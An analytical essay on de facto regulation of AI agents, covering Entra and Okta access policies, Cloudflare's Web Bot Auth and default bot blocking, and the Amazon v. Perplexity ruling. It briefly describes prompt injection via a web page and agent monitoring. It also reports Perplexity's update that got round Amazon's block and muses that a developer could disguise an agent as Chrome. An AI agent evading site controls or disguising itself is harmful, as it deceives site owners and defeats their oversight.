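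This is Okta's description of its own product, which it introduced as a research release for selected customers, so it is evidence of what Okta designed the gateway to do, not of how well it works. A gateway covers only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that still has an old GitHub token can bypass it and go to GitHub directly. Companies may also end up with several gateways, each with its own rules and records, and Thiemann names gateway proliferation as an emerging issue.

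Gateways also vary in how much of a call they check. Okta describes control over which tools an agent may use. In December 2025, AWS previewed a policy feature for its AgentCore gateway that can also check the details of a call, such as the amount of a refund. A spending limit requires a gateway that can check these details, or a limit in the purchasing system itself.

Okta has also moved some decisions from employees to administrators. With its Agent SSO product, an agent requests access to another application through the identity provider, which checks whether a policy already allows it, so the employee doesn't have to click through a consent screen each time. This reduces the thoughtless clicking that NIST warned about, but it also lets an agent use an employee's access to an application without asking the employee at the time.

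### A policy for the toner agent

An employer could write the following policy for its supplies agent:

> The supplies agent may use only the purchasing system, or no system at all if its risk level is high. It may order office supplies from approved shops, up to $200 per order. Any other order goes to the office manager.

Conditional Access can enforce the first two sentences, as long as the agent acts under its own identity. The administrator would create one policy that blocks every resource except the purchasing system and another that blocks all resources when the risk level is high. The other two sentences require a gateway that can read the shop, the goods and the price in each order.

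The agent finds that toner is running low. To order $140 worth from the usual shop, it requests a token for the purchasing system from Entra. The agent has permission to use that system and a low risk level, so neither block applies and Entra issues the token. The agent then submits the order through the gateway. The shop is on the approved list and the price is below $200, so the gateway passes the order on and records it.

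That afternoon the shop offers a discount on larger quantities, and the agent tries to order $260 worth. Its token may still be valid, and if not, Entra will issue another, because the agent, the resource and the risk level haven't changed. Entra doesn't receive the price, but the gateway does, so it blocks the order and refers it to the office manager. Without a gateway, the order would have gone through unless the purchasing system had its own spending limit.

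### What these rules cannot express

The same policy would let the agent spend $140 on toner for a printer the office no longer has, because the agent has permission, the shop is on the approved list and the price is acceptable. It would also let the agent place ten $140 orders in a week, unless someone had added a limit on total spending. An administrator can add that limit, but no list of limits will prevent every foolish purchase.

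The problem is greater when an agent reads information than when it buys things. An employee may let an agent read her mail to find a delivery date. The permission covers all of her mail and doesn't record why she granted it, but Microsoft treats it as fairly modest because it covers only one person's data. The agent could read her messages about a medical appointment while looking for the date without violating the access policy.

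Microsoft's risk level largely compares an agent with its own habits and with known attacks, so it doesn't fill this gap. Under that comparison, an agent that has ordered the wrong toner every month since its first day is behaving normally. A harmless surge in sign-ins while the office prepares for a conference may look suspicious.

Some vendors say their products can do more. Biometric Update's *Identity control plane emerges as next battleground for AI agents* reports Orchid Security's claim that its software monitors whether an agent's "intent aligns with expected behavior". The claim comes from a press release, and the article reports no test of how often the software is right. Microsoft offers network controls that try to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in text that it will read. These controls check the content of messages as well as who is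 asking for what. They might catch a web page that tells the agent to buy 500 cartridges, but they wouldn't catch the agent's own decision to buy the wrong ones.

### Who writes the rules?

The employer's administrator set the supplies agent's entire policy, including the purchasing system, the approved shops and the $200 limit, and can change any of it at any time. It is therefore reasonable to object that Microsoft and Okta sell access controls but don't regulate agents, because their customers decide what each agent can access. A company that restricts its own agents is managing them, so if customers write all the rules, there is no de facto regulation inside organisations.

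Before an administrator starts writing a policy, vendors have already chosen the conditions it can contain, the default settings, the way the system calculates risk and the outside agents it can cover. Microsoft also forbids some permissions outright.

Administrators can write access policies using only the conditions the platform offers. For an agent with its own identity, Conditional Access can't require approval by a person or limit where the agent connects from. Microsoft says there are few controls because agents don't log in interactively and don't supply the device and session signals that people's logins do. The short list is therefore mostly a product limitation rather than a rule about how agents should behave. It is also getting longer. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) previewed a way to give agents privileged access only when they need it.

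Customers sometimes notice the platforms' limits. On a question page that Perina (2026) posted for Microsoft, a customer asked in March how to notify the owner of any agent that had gone unused for 30 days. One employee suggested existing tools for reviewing access. Another replied that "Agent 365 doesn't support this yet", but that administrators could get much the same result with automated rules (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft later previewed its own inactivity policy, which waits 60 days, along with a way for customers to create other lifecycle policies. The customer could not set a 30-day period directly because the product was unfinished, and Microsoft had no apparent objection to that period.

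Default settings give Microsoft more influence. It adds ready-made policies to customers' systems, including one that blocks high-risk agents. They begin in "report-only" mode, which shows what they would have blocked. According to its documentation, Microsoft turns them on at least 45 days after they appear, with 28 days' warning, if the customer does nothing. A note in the documentation allows for faster activation in some cases. *Managed Policies* (2026) records an August 2026 edit that changed the period in that note from 45 days to 30. Customers can't rename or delete the policies, and Microsoft may update them as threats change.

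But customers can turn these policies off or exempt particular agents, so the objection holds for any company whose administrator keeps up with such notices. A small firm may have no such administrator. It may learn of the policy only when Entra blocks one of its agents, and until then Microsoft has in effect chosen the rule.

The risk level is harder for customers to control. Microsoft says that its machine-learning algorithms calculate the level for ordinary user accounts, and it has chosen which kinds of behaviour count as suspicious for agents. An employer that writes the rule "block high-risk agents" therefore leaves Microsoft to define "high-risk", the most important term in the rule. Microsoft says that legitimate agents are unaffected, but it also lets administrators overrule the result for a particular agent by marking a false alarm as safe, though perhaps only after the agent has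 been blocked for a day.

Microsoft also decides which outside agents are easy to register. At first, it offered to copy agents into its registry from four outside platforms: Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. By November 2026 it was extending Entra identities to agents from eleven platforms, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, SAP and Oracle, and expected to finish in December. A company whose agents run elsewhere can still register them, but has to do more of the work itself.

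Registration can also become compulsory for agents that are already running. On 1 May 2026, Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) announced that Microsoft would begin retiring an older registration interface on 15 June. Agents registered only through the old interface would "stop functioning" unless customers registered them again through the new one. Microsoft was replacing software rather than setting rules for what the agents did, but customers still had 45 days to comply, and an administrator's policy could not extend the deadline.

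The strongest evidence against the objection is that Microsoft has a list of powers customers can't give to agents. For example, an IT department can't give an agent full control of all user accounts, even if it only wants the agent to set up new staff and remove people who leave. Microsoft blocks that permission for agents, and even an administrator can't approve it. Agents also can't hold the role of Global Administrator, which has the widest powers in Entra. Microsoft explains that such powers are meant for a careful human, and that an agent could use them to delete users or change security settings.

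Microsoft limits what other companies' agents may do by refusing to let them hold certain roles. Where it draws the line is a matter of judgement. Microsoft describes the roles it allows as less privileged, but they include Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Billing Administrator, which some companies would hesitate to give to an agent. Microsoft also used to forbid customers to give agents any role that the customers had designed themselves, but it had lifted that ban by November 2026.

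Whether the rule amounts to de facto regulation depends on how hard it is to avoid. Microsoft applies the list to agent identities but not to ordinary applications, so an IT department that builds its own agent could register it as an ordinary application and request the permission that way. Microsoft advises against this, and the company would lose the controls and records that Entra provides for agents. But the agent might still be able to do the work, so for such a company the rule is closer to strong advice.

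A company that uses Copilot Studio has fewer options, because its agents get an agent identity whether or not the company wants them to have one. It would have to rebuild the agent with another tool to avoid the ban. Buying Okta for AI Agents wouldn't remove the ban, because the user accounts are in Entra and Microsoft decides who may have full control of them.

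## How websites decide which agents to admit

An employer can give its toner-buying agent a token for the company's purchasing system, but that token isn't valid on an outside shop's website. The shop must itself identify who sent each request (recognition) and then decide whether to admit it (admission).

Recognising an agent is separate from admitting it. A newspaper may know that a request came from ChatGPT's agent and refuse it because agents don't look at advertisements. A shop may admit an agent without realising it if the agent's requests look like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Sites increasingly use a shared technical protocol to recognise agents, but whether an agent is admitted depends on each site's settings. For a large part of the web, Cloudflare designs those settings and chooses the defaults.

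### How a site recognises an agent

Programs have long identified themselves with a User-Agent header, a line of text in each request that names the software. Anyone can copy that text, and an agent that drives a Chrome browser may legitimately send Chrome's name so that pages display properly. Many sites therefore check the sender's IP address as well, but customers of a cloud company often share addresses, and the company may reassign them. An operator could instead agree on a secret with each site its agent visits, but that would be unmanageable for more than a few sites.

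Cloudflare listed these problems in May 2025, when it proposed that agents sign their requests. The proposal became Web Bot Auth, now a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current version. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. If the toner agent's maker adopted the protocol, it would work like this:

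1. The maker generates a pair of linked keys. The private key creates signatures and stays secret. The public key lets anyone check a signature but not create one.
2. The maker publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed address on its own domain.
3. The agent signs parts of each request with the private key and adds three headers. `Signature` holds the signature, `Signature-Input` lists what it covers and when it expires, and `Signature-Agent` says where to find the directory.
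4. The shop fetches the public key from the directory and keeps a copy for later requests. A network service in front of the shop, such as Cloudflare, can do this on its behalf.
5. The shop or the network service checks the signature. If it is valid, the shop can treat the directory's address as the sender's identity, and can log, slow down, allow or block requests from that address.

An order for toner might begin as follows, with the long codes shortened. The agent's address would normally start with "https://".

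```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="supplies-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796115600; expires=1796115660;
                 keyid="k7Qd..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:mV3x...:
```

`@authority` stands for the shop's domain. The two long numbers are times in seconds since the start of 1970, so this signature is valid for one minute from 9 a.m. UTC on 1 December 2026. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures.

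### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key that matches the published public key signed a message to this shop. It doesn't prove that the agent is honest or show who runs it. A ticket tout could buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. The signature also doesn't identify the office manager or show that anyone at the office wanted toner, because the protocol doesn't cover users or delegation. To check those things, a shop would need something like the delegation tokens that South and colleagues proposed.

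The signature above covers the shop's domain but not the page or the contents of the order, so it doesn't prove what the agent ordered. Anyone who captured the request could attach the signature to a different order at the same shop until the minute ran out. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page's path and a digest, a short code computed from the contents. Meunier and Major made the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no contents to protect.

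A site can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, an agent whose maker hasn't adopted the protocol, or an attacker. Meunier and Major write that the protocol gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. They also accept that an operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again with a new one. The protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next.

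Google's agents show why a site can't yet rely on signatures alone. In March 2026 Google documented a user agent called Google-Agent, used by agents that run on its infrastructure at a user's request. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs only some of its agents' requests, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well. A shop that rejected every unsigned request from Google-Agent would turn away some real customers.

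Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which asks bots to avoid certain pages. Search Engine Journal reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers follow this file even when a user has sent them to a page, but Google-Agent doesn't. A site that wants to keep Google-Agent out therefore has to block it as well as recognise it.

### How Cloudflare decides which agents to trust

A small shop is unlikely to check signatures itself or research every agent's reputation. If it uses Cloudflare, it can rely on Cloudflare's lists and settings for much of this work.

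Cloudflare's own figures suggest that many sites use its services. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* puts its share at more than 20% of web domains, and Cloudflare says its checks for human visitors appear 7.67 billion times a day. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated, and Rijo gives a figure of 57.4% of requests. Cloudflare sells tools for managing this traffic, so it benefits if people believe there is a lot of it. Automated traffic also includes search crawlers and programs that check whether a site is working, so these figures don't show how much comes from AI agents.

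Cloudflare keeps a public directory of the bots it recognises. The directory has long listed verified bots, such as search crawlers, whose owners are open about what they do. In August 2025 Cloudflare added a separate class of signed agents. Lee's *The age of agents* explains that a signed agent generally takes its instructions from an end user, that its platform signs requests with Web Bot Auth, and that the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the remote browsers of Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

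Cloudflare classifies its Browser Rendering product as a signed agent because customers can use this remote browser for almost anything. It classifies its URL Scanner, which runs on the same browser, as a verified bot because the scanner has a single owner and a single purpose.

Operators must apply for a place in the directory. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, but it doesn't treat an agent as verified until the operator has registered its key directory. Verification affects admission because Cloudflare's bot settings block unverified bots by default.

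Until July 2026, those settings let verified bots in by default. Lee and Becker then announced that verification would only make a bot eligible for admission, and that the site's settings for the bot's category would decide the rest. All customers, including those who pay nothing, can now set rules for three categories:

- Search covers bots that index a site so that they can answer questions about it later.
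- Agent covers bots that visit a site to do something for a person, usually while the person waits.
- Training covers bots that collect text and images to train AI models.

Lee and Becker also announced new defaults, from 15 September 2026, for domains that join Cloudflare. These would block the Agent and Training categories on pages with advertisements and allow Search everywhere. They reason that an advertisement shows the site's owner wanted a person to see the page. The default would stop an honest, verified agent from reading a recipe to someone who is cooking if the page has an advertisement. Site owners can change the setting, but Cloudflare has decided whose interests come first if they don't.

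Some of Cloudflare's conditions concern what a bot does after its visit. Cloudflare records whether each bot stores nothing, keeps excerpts with a link back, or reproduces whole pages. It doesn't verify bots that reproduce whole pages, and it removes verified status from bots that abuse a site's stated preferences. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". Unlike the signing protocol, these conditions are general rules of conduct with a penalty for breaking them.

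Sites can also charge for admission. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a scheme in which a site answers a crawler's request with a demand for payment. Cloudflare had to know which crawler to charge. In August 2026 it announced wallets for agents and extended paid access from crawlers to any program (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). Identity is optional in the new scheme, which suggests that some agents may be able to pay for access anonymously.

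### One bad user among thousands

Many people may use the same agent service, and a site can't easily tell them apart. Suppose someone uses a popular shopping agent to test stolen credit cards on a shop's site. If the shop blocks that agent, it also blocks the honest customers who use it. Cloudflare has illustrated this problem with the example of people who only want to order pizza.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposes ways for sites to deal with the people behind AI agents. One is the Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against a single account without blocking the whole service. A hash is a code computed from other data, such as an account number. The same data always produces the same code, but recovering the data from the code is difficult. A shop can therefore block a card thief's code without learning the thief's name.

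Cloudflare's post argues that users and sites should have the same relationship and responsibilities whether or not the user acts through an agent. It was written for agents hosted in the cloud and mostly leaves aside those that run on a user's own computer. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take this work to standards bodies but did not name its members.

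A code that hides a person's name can still reveal which sites they visit. If a service sent every site the same code for the same customer, a bookshop and a pharmacy could compare records and learn that one person had visited both. A different code for each site would prevent this, but other shops could not then recognise a thief whom one shop had blocked.

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026, let a browser show a website that a person is involved without revealing who it is. A site that already has good reason to believe a visitor is human, perhaps because of a long purchase history, gives the visitor's browser some anonymous tokens. The browser can later show a token to another site so that the visitor doesn't have to solve a puzzle or log in. The designers intend that sites won't be able to use the tokens to track anyone.

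Cloudflare is developing PACT with Shopify and the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox, and the group plans to submit it for standardisation (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). Cloudflare gave no launch date. It also didn't say who would issue the tokens, which Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* considers an important gap. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* later explained that sites could issue tokens to people they know from logins, behaviour or purchases. This favours large shops and services because they know the most people.

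Websites that accept anonymous tokens could also start requiring proof of more than being human. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes a warning that once sites can check anonymous proofs, "what gets proven can expand". It gives the example of a site that requires a Google account, which would lock out people without one even though they remained anonymous.

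Agents could have anonymous credentials of their own. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets sites admit the bots they want and limit how many requests those bots send, without linking any request to a particular sender. Web Bot Auth instead gives each operator a public identity that sites can remember.

### Shopping with Visa and Mastercard

A merchant that takes payment from an agent needs to know more than which service sent the request. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* lists three things merchants want to know: whether the agent is an approved shopping agent or a malicious bot, whether it represents a returning customer, and whether the customer gave it instructions that the merchant should follow. Web Bot Auth helps with the first but not the other two.

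Visa and Mastercard have built schemes on the same signatures. Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare, and Mastercard's scheme is called Agent Pay. Cloudflare (2025) announced the work in October 2025 as a way for agents to shop at millions of merchants. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank later completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

These schemes could make it easier for a shop to admit an unfamiliar agent, because a card network already has a relationship with the shop and the customer's bank. But they also give card networks influence over which agents get in. If shops come to accept only agents that a card network has approved, even an agent that compares prices without buying anything may need that approval.

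### Does an approved list close the open web?

On the open web, anyone can publish a site or write a program that visits one without asking permission. Critics fear that this will end if programs need to be on one company's list. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, praises the signatures but objects to Cloudflare's position as "the arbiter and on-ramp". According to Nemethi, operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes them from the list if their traffic stops. Large companies can easily meet these conditions, but a new or specialised agent may have too few users to generate enough traffic.

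Under the protocol, anyone can publish a key without Cloudflare's permission, and any site can check signatures on its own server. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a simple format for registries, which are lists of the addresses where agents publish their keys. A university could keep a registry of research agents, for example, and a site could use that list alongside Cloudflare's or instead of it. Cloudflare has published software that reads several registries at once.

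The IETF group working on the protocol has similar aims. Its charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, requires the group to consider the openness of the web and avoid "architectural bottlenecks". The group won't rate the reputation of individual bots, but sites still want to know which signed agents deserve trust. Someone outside the group will have to tell them, which makes whoever keeps the most popular list of trusted agents more important.

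Cloudflare also argues that site owners choose whom to admit. They can override its defaults, and in July 2026 the company promised to make verification more open and transparent. Some selection is necessary, because a list of everyone who could sign a request would include ticket touts, and sites would have no reason to use it. Even Nemethi accepts that vetting makes the verified label more reliable. The disagreement is over who does the vetting and whether small operators have a fair chance of passing.

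### A lone developer's agent

Suppose a developer writes an agent that checks the timetables of 50 local swimming pools for herself and a few neighbours. It visits each site once a day, follows robots.txt and signs every request. She has published her key with an email address for complaints, but her agent is not in any registry.

Some of the pools run their own websites without a service like Cloudflare. They probably don't check signatures and won't notice one extra visit a day, so the agent still gets in.

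Other pools use Cloudflare with its default bot settings. Cloudflare can confirm that the agent's signature is genuine, but the settings block the agent because it isn't verified. The developer can apply for verification, which Lee and Becker write requires an operator to represent itself honestly and not abuse its access. She meets both conditions, but her 50 visits a day may be too few if Cloudflare applies the traffic threshold that Nemethi described. That threshold may have changed, since Nemethi wrote almost a year before Cloudflare promised to open up the process. Even if her agent is verified, a pool that joined Cloudflare after the September change could block it from the timetable because the page carries an advertisement for swimming lessons.

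She could email the pools and ask each for an exception. Some would probably agree, but others would ignore her or not know how to change the setting. Web Bot Auth was supposed to make such requests unnecessary, since Meunier and Major wanted agents and sites to be able to deal with each other without prior arrangement.

A friend could add her agent to a registry of small, well-behaved agents. Cloudflare points out that anyone may publish such a registry, but it would help her only if the pools used it. A pool that relies on Cloudflare's settings is unlikely to look for another registry. In October 2025 Cloudflare was working on adding registries to its bot management tools. If it makes outside registries easy to select, or includes some by default, it will have a much stronger reply to critics.

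She could also run the agent on a larger platform that sites already recognise. Amazon's AgentCore Browser signs requests with a key that belongs to the service, so her agent would benefit from Amazon's reputation. But Amazon plans to give each customer a separate key so sites can tell them apart. This would be fairer to Amazon's other customers, who would no longer suffer for her mistakes, but her agent would again be unfamiliar to sites. Lee and Becker concede that trust of this kind may not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable".

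The critics are therefore right about this developer, at the sites that keep Cloudflare's default settings. Those settings are de facto regulation for her because she can avoid them only by persuading dozens of pools, one by one, to change them. They aren't regulation for the pools, which can change them at any time. Pointing out that site owners can choose their settings is a good answer to a pool that complains about Cloudflare's power, but it doesn't help someone whose access depends on choices the pools never consciously made. The number of people in her position depends on how many sites keep the defaults, which the 20% figure doesn't measure because it counts every domain behind Cloudflare, whatever its settings.

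Her easiest option may be to remove the signature and make the agent look like Chrome. At one visit a day, it might well go unnoticed and get better access than when it identified itself honestly, which is the opposite of what Cloudflare wants. But if Cloudflare detected the disguise, she would find it harder to get the agent verified later, because she could no longer show that she had represented it honestly.

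## The user's consent against the site owner's refusal

Unlike a timetable agent, which reads pages open to anyone, a shopping agent often works inside a customer's password-protected account. If the customer wants the agent there and the shop doesn't, each can claim the right to decide.

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose optional AI agent can shop for the user. Perplexity accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant", according to Customer Experience Dive. Amazon replied that apps that offer to buy things for customers should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part.

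### The case for the user

Perplexity's position depends on an argument about delegated authority:

1. A customer may log in to her account, compare products and buy them.
2. Whatever she may do there herself, she may also do through a tool or a helper.
3. An agent that follows her instructions is a tool or a helper.
4. So she may shop through the agent, even if the shop objects.

Agency law has long started from a similar idea, that someone who acts through another person acts herself. There is also the practical argument that if a site could make a tool unlawful just by objecting to it, other tools that people use to change how a website works for them could be at risk too. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists ad blockers, price trackers, translators and screen readers among them.

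One objection is that the customer's permission may be narrower than the argument requires. Her right to use the account comes largely from the shop's terms, and those may require her to use it in person, just as a gym member can't send a friend in her place. But some of the information in the account is hers regardless of the terms. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, describes these tools as automating "a user's access to their own information". This is a good reason to let an agent read her old orders but a weaker reason to let it place new ones, because with a new order she is asking the shop to do something for her.

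Using an agent can also change what a user does, since it can compare thousands of prices when she might compare a few dozen in an evening. People also can't delegate some tasks, such as sitting an exam or voting, but buying toner isn't personal in that way, and office staff have always done it for their employers. A shop that worries about volume can limit how many requests each customer sends without banning agents.

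An agent may do more than follow the user's instructions. Perplexity's servers tell the Assistant how to navigate the shop. At the appeal hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to go in itself. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, according to Stockopedia. A customer who asks for toner also hasn't considered every choice the agent will make, such as whether to accept a monthly subscription in return for a discount. As the agent makes more of these choices, her consent covers less of what it does.

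### The case for the owner

Amazon's side of the argument starts from the shop's computers:

1. The owner of a computer system may set the terms on which others use it.
2. Agents bring risks and costs that human customers don't.
3. The owner bears some of these and can't manage them without the power to refuse.
4. So the owner may refuse an agent, even if a customer has authorised it.

Amazon gave examples of such risks in September 2026, when it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

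Few people dispute that site owners may set some terms, but the law limits what those terms can be. A shop can't turn customers away because of their race, for example. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement. The comparison is imperfect, because a delivery app puts its own storefront between the restaurant and the diner, whereas a Comet user is already Amazon's customer and has logged in to her own account. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon has tested its own agent, "Buy For Me", which buys from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. This is consistent with Amazon's position on shopping agents only if those companies can refuse too.

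Perplexity argued that Amazon cared more about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements than about security, which Amazon denied, FindLaw reports. Lost advertising costs the shop money but does not harm the customer. It is therefore a poor reason to override her choice in the name of protecting her, though it may be a good reason for the shop to want different terms.

Many of the risks would justify conditions rather than a ban. A shop could require agents to identify themselves, cap what they spend or make their users responsible for mistaken orders. But neither side has much reason to act first. Perplexity chose not to send a User-Agent string that would have shown when the Assistant was active. Amazon had said the string would let it block the Assistant, so identifying the agent would have got it shut out. But a shop can't set reasonable conditions for agents it can't recognise.

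The two conclusions could both hold. A customer's consent could mean that sending an agent to a shop's site does the shop no legal wrong, while the shop remains free to block the agent. The Amazon case has so far dealt only with whether the agent's maker accessed the site without authorisation. Whether a shop has a duty to admit the agent is a separate legal question.

### Amazon takes Perplexity to court

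Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes what happened next, according to Amazon's complaint. A Perplexity executive said Comet was not "agentic", although the company marketed it that way. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer sent a formal demand accusing Perplexity of covertly intruding into Amazon's websites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

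Amazon sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon argued in its complaint that using "code rather than a lockpick" made Perplexity's trespass no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025).

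On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store while the case continued. She thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

Chesney relied on a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, users had let an outside company act in their Facebook accounts. The court held that the users' permission wasn't enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. It gave the example of someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank may throw him out even though the friend agreed to let him use the box. IAPP's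 *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* gives the opposing view, that Comet didn't get around a gate because the account holder had already opened it by logging in.

Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the case. Supporters of Perplexity included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Trade associations for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs, since their members face similar decisions about agents.

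### Why the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit ruled on 4 August 2026, and its decision depended on the route that each request took. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the system as the judges understood it. An order for toner would work like this:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find toner on Amazon.
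2. Comet, which runs on the user's own computer, fetches a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser features such as address autofill. Amazon answered that the agent was on Perplexity's system and sent and received the messages, even if they went through the user's computer, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025).

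Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, agreed with Perplexity. The Supreme Court had defined "access" as entering a computer system or part of one, and Smith found that only the user's browser did this. The Assistant could not itself violate the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. Smith considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced it was. Instructing it from a distance did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The claim under California law was likely to fail for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

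The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, Perplexity's users might be committing a crime by helping it. They doubted that Congress had meant to make criminals of people who use a browser to shop. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits, and courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for that, since they had chosen to use it. The judges also found the evidence of a security risk limited. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) also reports that they concluded an injunction would impair consumer choice and needlessly hold back a new technology. These findings weaken Amazon's claim that agents bring serious risks,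 but only on the evidence in this case. A company that could document stolen passwords or a wave of mistaken orders would have a better argument.

EFF welcomed the ruling as a commonsense reading of the law and said that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully smaller ones. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) also welcomed it but noted that the court had not overruled *Power Ventures*.

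In *Power Ventures* the judges assumed that the outside company had entered Facebook's computers, and asked whether it had permission. In the Amazon case they decided that Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's computers, so they didn't have to decide whether the customer's permission or Amazon's counted. If a company itself enters a site's computers, *Power Ventures* still applies, and the owner's refusal can override the user's consent.

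### What the ruling left open

Many agents, unlike the Assistant, run on servers the developer owns or rents and contact websites from there. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that developers of such agents face a greater legal risk. Developers that exercise more control over what their agents do may also face a greater risk. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the court expressly declined to decide those cases.

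As a side effect, the ruling gives developers a reason to build agents that are harder for sites to recognise. An agent in the cloud can sign its requests and send them from known addresses, so a site can recognise it fairly easily. An agent in the user's browser looks much more like the user, and the ruling gives it more protection.

The ruling also didn't require Amazon to admit anyone. Amazon may still block agents by technical means, and the court said in a footnote that Amazon could regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in saying that, as a result, no statute allows retailers to bar agent traffic. The decision concerned two statutes and one product, at an early stage of the case. WSGR Data Advisor also mentions a federal law against bypassing technical protections that the court didn't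 consider.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September 2026 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to San Francisco.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law rather than hacking law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. This is only an accusation, but the August ruling rested on the evidence then available about how those servers worked. If that evidence was materially wrong, the ruling protects Perplexity much less.

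Amazon had blocked Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Amazon was therefore still enforcing a general rule against agents it hadn't approved, even after losing the appeal.

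### WhatsApp and the duty to admit rivals

Competition law can require a company to open its system to others, which the Ninth Circuit didn't do. In the European Union, a dominant company may not abuse its position, and refusing to deal with rivals is sometimes an abuse. Whether it is depends on how the refusal affects competition, not on whether a particular user consented.

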